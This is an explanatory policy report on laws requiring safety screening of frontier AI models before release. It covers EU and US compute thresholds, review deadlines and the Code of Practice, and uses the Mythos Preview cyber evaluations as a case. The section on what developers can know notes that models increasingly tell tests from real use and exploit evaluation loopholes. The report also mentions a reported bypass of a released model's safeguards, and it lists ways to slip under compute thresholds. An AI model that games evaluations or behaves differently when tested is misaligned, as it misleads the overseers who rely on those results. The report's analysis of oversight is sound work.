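# Legally required safety screening of AI models before release, and how accurate it can be by the deadline

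## What pre-release screening is and why laws now ask for it

Pre-release screening means checking a new artificial intelligence model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company that built it can use it. Developers began doing this on their own initiative, and most of it is still voluntary. But since 2024, the European Union and several American states have made parts of it a legal duty, and federal proposals in the United States would go further. Some of them also give a government reviewer a fixed number of days, called a review period, to examine a model before release.

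### What a developer can know before release

The models at issue are general-purpose, so the same one can draft a letter, answer a chemistry question and write a working program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers make such a model by running enormous amounts of data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strength of the connections between them, known as weights, when the network makes mistakes. The model's abilities form during training, sometimes unpredictably, rather than being programmed by hand, so developers learn what it can do largely by testing it.

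A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so laws usually use training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. California's current law, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

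Before release, a developer can put exam questions to the model, set it tasks in a simulated environment and pay experts to try to misuse it. The scores depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. Even when testers are careful, the results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Tests often overstate practical usefulness because they leave out the complications of real tasks. They can also miss dangers, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

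Some facts do not exist until people use the model, such as which products other companies build on it, how many users try to misuse it and what wording gets past its refusals. In June 2026, days after the American developer Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the US Treasury Secretary about a way around the model's safeguards, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

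### Capability, safeguards, reach and risk

"Dangerous model" can mean several things, and one example helps distinguish them. In *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026), Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

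That is a statement about capability, meaning what the model can do when used without restraint. The British government's AI Security Institute measured this independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

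Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and checks on who holds an account. They can change without any change in the model's capabilities. For example, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that hand questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, and released the same underlying model without some of those safeguards under the Mythos name.

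Reach is how many people and businesses use a model, and through which products. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. This was already a release, in that people outside the developer could use the model. Its reach was very small, though, whereas Fable 5 was available to anyone who wanted it.

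Risk is the chance and severity of actual harm, which depends on a model's capability, safeguards and reach, and on its targets. A test score therefore settles much less about risk than it seems to. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks to which it already had access. But the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

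Screening is a quick assessment that sorts models into those that may go ahead and those that need closer study. A full assessment is that closer study, and it covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the risk that remains. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers has a similar step, which lets a signatory skip an outside evaluation if its model is similar enough to one that already counts as safe.

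Either procedure can pass a dangerous model (a false clearance) or hold back one that is safe enough (a false alarm). For any given test, a stricter pass mark leads to fewer false clearances but more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both. A false clearance is hardest to undo when the developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. False alarms are harder to notice, because nobody sees how the model would have behaved after release.

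Developers have options between clearing a model and holding it back. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them anyway with extra safeguards. Whether that was prudent depends on how good the safeguards were, so the safeguards need to be assessed too.

### Four kinds of legal duty

Laws and proposals differ less in the tests they imagine than in who gets to see the results and who can act on them.

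The mildest duty is to publish an assessment. California's SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to post a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, before or when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also say how much outside evaluators were involved. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. Developers set their own danger thresholds, and no state official has to approve the release, but a developer breaks the law if it violates its own published framework or makes materially false statements about it.

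A stronger duty is to assess a model against a standard that someone else helps set. The EU AI Act is the main example. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, lists four obligations that the Act places on developers of the most capable models: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents, and keep it secure. The Act words these broadly and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which companies can choose to sign. The developer still carries out the assessment or chooses who does.

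Another possible requirement is that developers give a reviewer access. OpenAI has proposed mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. CAISI could not block a model. If it had not finished by the deadline, the developer could release the model, a rule known as deemed clearance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

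The strictest duty is to obtain permission before releasing a model. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make the Department of Energy, which has long experience of supercomputing and national security research, responsible for granting it. Ho, an expert cited in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, urged lawmakers to pair checks before release with reports of harm afterwards. Ho and two colleagues had written that testing before deployment "alone cannot identify all AI risks."

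Real bills combine these elements. If a regulator does nothing, a model stays off the market under a law that requires permission for release, but goes ahead under one that gives the regulator a power to suspend. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a power to suspend. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model upon finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

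### From SB 1047 to Mythos

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious American attempt to legislate on this. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it applied to "covered models", chiefly those that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before using such a model for almost anything beyond training and evaluation, even inside the company, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill also required developers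 to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to undergo yearly outside audits.

SB 1047 would have imposed a duty to assess models, with a prohibition attached. The developer would have made the first judgement about its own model, without needing an official to sign off.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. The bill partly addressed the complaint about size by letting a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. But the agency could not have removed the $100 million cost floor, so the bill would still not have covered a cheap but dangerous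 new model. The complaint about settings is harder for any pre-release law to address, because much of a model's eventual use can only be guessed at before release. Newsom did agree with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The EU had finished its AI Act a few months earlier, in June 2024. The Act covers more models and a wider range of harms than SB 1047 would have, but its duties are lighter. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have put obligations on the companies that supply computing power. EU legislators never considered either measure. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

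After his veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and favoured transparency. SB 53, also by Wiener, followed and became law on September 29, 2025. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. None of the three kept the shutdown requirement. Drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE included mandatory outside evaluation, but only the Illinois bill kept it in its final version. In CSIS's reading, the heaviest proposals failed and those closest to existing industry practice passed, and the sequence of drafts supports this.

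The US federal government, meanwhile, was trying to limit AI laws. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing onerous regulation. In December, he signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those laws.

Anthropic then announced Mythos Preview but said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the next day that the company wanted software makers to test the model against their own products before attackers had anything like it. Anthropic had withheld a finished model from general release because of its own test results. No law had required this, and none would have stopped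 a less cautious developer from releasing such a model.

The White House's tone changed within weeks. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe." In June, Trump signed a milder order asking developers to submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block high-risk releases, neither of which the order included.

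In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes review by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that the government would license. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still waiting in committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### A fixed date and slow evidence

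Lawmakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Regulating early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may allow the harm to happen first. SB 53 is partly a response to this dilemma. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as requiring companies to disclose evidence about risks so that later policy can rest on stronger evidence. A deadline for assessing a model creates the same dilemma for its reviewer, who cannot wait for next year's data.

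The Mythos case illustrates the problem of timing. Anthropic and many of its partners had been using the model for weeks before the April announcement. For many of the flaws, the company then published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove it held the details, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Outsiders could not check those findings until the flaws were repaired. Anthropic gave itself 90 days to report publicly on what it had learned. It released Fable 5, with safeguards it thought good enough for the general public, 63 days after the announcement; Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly that was. A 30-day review that began on April 7 would have ended on May 7, more than a month before the version with those safeguards came out.

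The AI Security Institute's results were incomplete in other ways. It capped each attempt at the simulated attack at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving when the attempts reached the cap, so the scores are better read as a minimum than as the model's limit. More days of testing would have allowed longer runs, but would not have shown how the model performs against active defenders, because the simulated networks had none. The institute listed tests on defended networks as future work.

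## Deciding whether a model is covered

Before anyone assesses a model, someone has to decide whether the law applies to it, usually based on a single number, its training compute. This decision is itself a form of screening and can go wrong in the same two ways as any later test. A false clearance leaves a dangerous model outside the law, which is serious because no further legal check follows. A false alarm brings a harmless model under the law, which costs the developer money and takes up the reviewer's time.

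According to *Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of how general a model is, what it can do and how much systemic risk it carries (roughly, risk on a scale that affects the EU market or society as a whole). This is a demanding standard for the Act's own threshold, which is a count of arithmetic operations.

### The thresholds in Europe and America

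The European test is formally based on capability. *Article 51* of the Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish directly, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. That threshold was still in the consolidated text of July 2026.

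Once a developer knows that a model meets or will meet the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission. *Article 52* lets it argue in the same notice that the model is an exception. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof on the developer, who should send benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A developer cannot argue for an exception on the basis of good safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk rather than as proof that there is none.

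The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Article 52 sets no deadline for an answer, and a delay does not automatically clear the model. If the Commission agrees with the developer, the duties end on the day it notifies the developer. They can return if the facts behind the decision change.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold as California's SB 53, 10^26 operations, which is ten times the European one. Both then use financial thresholds to decide which developers have heavier duties. California has one such tier, based on revenue alone. The House text of the FRONTIER Act has two, and a developer must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold to enter either. The amounts cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. The duties accumulate from tier to tier, and Rep. Trahan's office summarises them.

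| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; undergo a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

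These tiers are a better measure of whether a company can afford to comply than of how dangerous its models are. A well-funded laboratory with no product yet could spend $10 billion on development and earn less than $50 million. It would then have only the duties in the top row, and no IVO would examine its work, however capable its model was.

The FRONTIER Act would also let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. In these reviews, the official is supposed to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, allowing for advances in algorithms and hardware. This aim is in tension with the ban on lowering thresholds, because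 better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Only Congress could lower it, so the official could reduce false alarms but not false clearances.

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. California's arrangement is weaker. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to act on them.

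### Working out the number

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute from two facts it knows before training starts. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, most of which are its weights. The other is the number of tokens it will train on. The approximation in the European Commission's guidelines is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

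The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust every parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly twice the EU threshold and less than a fifth of the American one, so the model would belong to the EU's systemic-risk class but would not be subject to SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

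The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of them, so putting the full parameter count into the formula would overstate their compute. A developer can instead work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission used this method on a language model with one billion parameters, which took 370,000 chip-hours, and got 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Another model on its list had 3.8 billion parameters and took only 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model needed almost nine times as much compute because its developer trained it for much longer, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a model crosses a compute threshold.

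The Commission accepts any method that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For the example model, the true value could then be anywhere from 1.26 × 10^25 to 2.34 × 10^25. All of that range is above the EU threshold, so an error of this size doesn't change whether the model is covered.

The margin of error does matter for a planned run of 9 × 10^24 operations, because the range of 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 includes the threshold of 10^25. A developer could report in good faith that its model was below the threshold and be wrong. Even if the estimate is exact, the model would pass the threshold with just over 10^24 further operations, about 11% of the original plan. The Commission therefore expects developers who start below the threshold to keep monitoring their total.

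Only training compute estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP leave real doubt about which side of the threshold a model is on. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, it passes through this range in about five months. Measurement error is a minor problem for a few developers at any one time, and a small part of what is wrong with compute thresholds.

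### What goes into the total

Rules about what to count can change the total by far more than 30%. The guidelines' general principle is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses another model to generate private training data, it counts the compute used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and research that only added to its staff's knowledge. It also leaves out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

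That last exclusion can make a large difference. Suppose a company uses the 1.8 × 10^25 model above to write three trillion tokens of text, then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on them. Writing the text takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations and training the small model about 3.6 × 10^23. The total is under 1.6 × 10^24, less than a sixth of the EU threshold, although much of the small model's ability comes from a parent model well above that threshold. The exclusion may matter less when a developer distils its own model. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

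A company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This test is indicative and the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For the example model, the threshold is 6 × 10^24 operations. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier cannot learn or estimate its training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to meet the test.

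The one-third rule exempts thousands of small companies from assessing models they have barely changed, but it is a weak test of danger. Training an open model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the original compute and may change the risk more than a year of ordinary improvements would.

The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent rule. It adds together the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The wording leaves some doubt about whether a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model must count the original training run. If it must, the bill would cover a great many small firms; otherwise, those firms could make a model considerably more dangerous without being covered. Anyone drafting a similar law should settle this in the text.

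### How well training compute tracks danger

Training compute predicts capability only roughly, and capability is only part of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute is a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. The evidence since then suggests that compute increasingly overestimates the risk of some models and underestimates the risk of others.

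False alarms increase because the thresholds are fixed while training runs get bigger. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations and two had used more than 10^26. To forecast how those numbers would change, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

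| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The median forecast for the higher line averages nearly two new models a month, with more of them towards the end of the period. Even the bottom of each forecast interval is several times the 2025 figure. The number of models a law covers could be lower than forecast, since some models are available only in countries such as China, or higher, since companies that modify a model may also have duties. The database is also weighted towards well-known models, so it probably misses some smaller ones.

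The growing number of models above the 10^25 threshold is a problem because not all of them are dangerous. The EU's legal test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and that standard rises every year while the threshold stays fixed. A model just above the threshold was near the frontier in 2023 and will probably be far behind it by 2028. Its developer will then have a good case for an exemption, and the Commission will have to judge each case separately. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one.

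One remedy is a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would suit a reviewer with a fixed staff. But developers would need to know how large their competitors' biggest runs were, which companies often keep secret. A model that was dangerous enough to examine last year could also fall outside the law this year only because someone else had trained a bigger one.

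False clearances are the more serious error, and they become more common because the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of five to ten times a year. An older Epoch AI analysis, *LLM inference price trends*, found annual falls of nine to 900 times, depending on the benchmark and the score.

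These are prices for running models, so they are only indirect evidence of how much compute it takes to train one. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and smaller profit margins, neither of which would bring a capable model below a compute threshold. But even a much slower decline in training compute would matter. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability fell only threefold a year, an ability that first appeared at 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. After three, it would take less than 4 × 10^24, and no law discussed here would presume a model trained with that much compute to be dangerous.

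Small models provide more direct evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Such a model might have 30 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the EU threshold. Epoch's comparison used tests of general knowledge and reasoning and a ranking by users, so the lag could be longer for hacking or biology. Even with a lag of two or three years, models below the thresholds would eventually be able to do what frontier models could do when lawmakers first worried about them.

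Training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on many tasks the longer they think (Ben Cottier, in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*). The British tests of Mythos Preview showed the same pattern. A user with a large budget can therefore get more out of a model than its developer saw in testing, with no change in its training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists letting a model think longer as one of four main ways around a threshold, along with fine-tuning, reusing what an existing model has learned (as in distillation), and expanding a small model into a larger one.

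It is hard to know how many dangerous models fall below the thresholds today. Finding out would require testing a sample of models below the thresholds for hazardous abilities, which the two laws and the bill don't require developers to do. Judged against Recital 111, training compute is probably still a fair predictor of which models are general, but it is a mediocre predictor of capability across models from different years and a poor predictor of systemic risk.

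### Why lawmakers use it anyway

The best argument for using compute to decide coverage is that developers can estimate it before training. They have to reserve chips and plan their data long before training begins, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, adds that compute is a quantity, which makes a clear legal threshold possible, and that outsiders can check it. A regulator with access to a developer's records could compare the claimed total with the number of chips and how long they ran, without needing access to the model.

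This makes compute useful for deciding whom to warn, even if it is a poor guide to what they will find. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed that developers notify the EU when they commit resources to pre-training, the long first stage of training on general data. They also asked for clearer rules on how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold, which is the difficulty with the 9 × 10^24 run. A notice at that stage could give a reviewer months to prepare, with almost no burden on the developer.

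Compute is also quick to check for developers far below the threshold. A university group can establish in a few minutes that its model took 10^22 operations to train and that the heavier duties do not apply.

### Triggers based on capability

A law could instead cover models according to what they can do. For example, it might apply to any model that solves a certain share of expert-level hacking exercises, whatever its size. This would cover a small but capable distilled model and exempt a large, harmless one. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 takes this approach, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

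Somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. If the duty to test comes from the same law, the rule is circular. If testing is voluntary, a developer can stay outside the law by not testing, or by testing with little effort. Scores depend on elicitation, so the same model could fall above or below the law's threshold depending on how many tokens and which tools the testers allowed. A workable law would have to specify the test and the level of effort, and both would need revising as models improved. The result would also come late, when the model was finished and waiting for release and the reviewer had had no time to prepare.

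The EU has a way to correct false clearances, but it is slow. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the presumption's threshold of 10^25, using criteria that include the number of users. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer, and the Commission may not notice that a small model is dangerous until people are using it. The panel is also new. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply, and that in late November they were still working out the scope of their first projects.

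A better design would check compute first and then capability. A fairly low compute threshold would decide which developers had to run a short, standard set of capability tests, and the results would decide which models needed a full assessment. Most false alarms would then require only a few days of testing. Regulators would need the power to lower the compute threshold as well as raise it. To include distilled models, the rules could cover any model trained largely on the outputs of a covered one, though a distiller could still conceal where its training data came from. The design also depends on the short tests being cheap enough to run on well over a hundred models and good enough to catch the dangerous ones.

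## What must be done before release under laws in force

In the EU and the American states, the developer of a model covered by the law mostly has to produce documents. It assesses its own model, writes up the findings and delivers or publishes them around the day of release. No official has to approve the model first. In China, by contrast, a developer must obtain a registration from the internet regulator before launching a chatbot for the general public.

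| Law | Applies from | Due by release | Who sees it | Can an official stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Evaluation and risk assessment | The Commission's AI Office; sometimes a public summary | No approval step, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Published report | Everyone | No |
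| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Published report | Everyone | Not on safety grounds |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Published report | Everyone | Not on safety grounds |
| China's generative AI measures | August 15, 2023 | Security assessment and filing | The internet regulator | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 22, 2026 | Nothing tied to the release date | The science ministry | No approval step, but the ministry can order violations corrected |

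California's is currently the only American law of this kind that affects a release. New York and Illinois have passed theirs, but neither applies until January 2027.

### The European notice

The first European deadline can fall before training begins. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a developer must give its notice "without delay" and within two weeks of the day the model meets the compute threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers usually know before the model meets the threshold because they reserve their chips in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

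The example model needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. If training runs for 180 days at a steady 10^23 operations a day, the total passes the EU threshold of 10^25 on day 100. A developer who read only the first half of the rule would send its notice by day 114.

Giving notice on day 114 would probably be far too late. The plan always called for 80% more compute than the threshold, so if the company reserved its chips and settled its plan 30 days before training started, it knew then that it would cross the threshold. Its notice was due two weeks later, 16 days before training started and 130 days before day 114.

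A later date is defensible if the developer did not know that its training run would cross the threshold. For example, a developer that had approved only 90 days of training, or 9 × 10^24 operations, and decided on day 90 to continue would have until day 104. Day 114 is right only if nobody at the company knew before day 100 that the run would cross the threshold, which is hard to believe if the company had already booked the chips. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* also reports that the duty extends to the planning phase.

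This gives developers a reason to plan in short stages, or at least to put only short stages in writing. The Commission can still designate a model it learns about some other way, but this is only a partial remedy because outsiders cannot see a training run.

The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It contains no test results, because the model may not exist yet.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

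Article 55 of the Act sets four safety duties for these models, and the first is to evaluate the model. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the evaluation must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, include documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and take place before the model first goes on the EU market. The Act does not set a pass mark or a number of days for the evaluation.

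The Code of Practice supplies much of what is missing for companies that sign it. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission, and the others have to show that they comply in another way. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online edition of the relevant part, the Code's text on the most capable models.

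Before release, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It always assesses four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each of these, the signatory defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, and explains which tiers it would accept and with what safeguards. It must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities or safeguards that users get around.

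A signatory commits not to release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged the chapter to go far beyond what the industry was doing at the time. But the company itself sets the threshold for unacceptable risk and decides whether its model exceeds it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the company's reasoning and can dispute it.

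It receives that reasoning in a Model Report, which includes the company's justification for going ahead, the results of its evaluations, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it has to provide an interim report that gives its reasons for proceeding and describes anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape. The interim report does not have to include the full evaluation results, so the regulator may first see them three weeks after the model's public release.

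Under the Code, companies commit to giving evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests competently. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", not as a fixed requirement. An evaluator who gets ten days can complain that the company has departed from the guidance, but the company may reply that this particular test was quick or familiar.

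Signatories also commit to using independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. One allows a company to go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must treat their absence as a source of extra uncertainty. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to search.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any way for it to cause harm that is materially different from those of the reference model. This exception will seldom apply to a new flagship model, since a company normally releases one because it scores higher than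 the last.

### One model's calendar

Suppose the company in the example plans to release its model on day 240, 60 days after training ends. It has signed the Code, which also requires a written safety framework no later than four weeks after the notice and no later than two weeks before release. Counting the start of training as day 0, and ignoring public holidays, its European calendar looks like this:

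| Day | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| −30 | Company reserves chips and settles the training plan |
| −16 | Notice to the Commission due |
| 0 | Training starts |
| 12 | Safety framework due |
| 100 | Running total passes 10^25 operations |
| 114 | Notice due only if nobody knew earlier that the run would cross the threshold |
| 180 | Training ends |
| 212 | Last day to start a 20-business-day evaluation |
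| 240 | Release; Model Report due |
| 261 | Full Model Report due if the company uses the permitted delay |

By the day of release, the AI Office will have known about this model for 256 days, but it may not yet have the full test results. The early notice is still useful because it gives the office eight months to ask questions, look at the company's framework and decide which models deserve attention.

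If the company waited until training ended on day 180 to advertise for outside evaluators, a four-week call and a four-week evaluation would take up 56 of the 60 days before release, leaving four days to act on the findings. A sensible company would recruit during training and try out its tests on unfinished versions, but the evaluators could test the final model only after training ended. If they found a serious problem on day 238, the Code would require new safeguards and another round of assessment, so the company should delay the release. The Code leaves that to the company, which may have customers waiting.

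California would require nothing of this company, because the model is below SB 53's threshold. If the company used ten times as much compute over the same 180 days, the model would pass the European threshold on day 10 and California's on day 100. SB 53 would apply to the company from day 0, because the text in AGORA includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute. The only Californian deadline tied to the release would be day 240, by which the company would have to publish its report on its website.

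### What the AI Office can do about a release

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. RANE's *Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, adds the power to withdraw a model from the EU market.

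These powers are strong, but a model goes on sale unless the office acts, and the office gets its best evidence on the day of release or later. Withdrawing a model is also of little use once customers have downloaded its weights.

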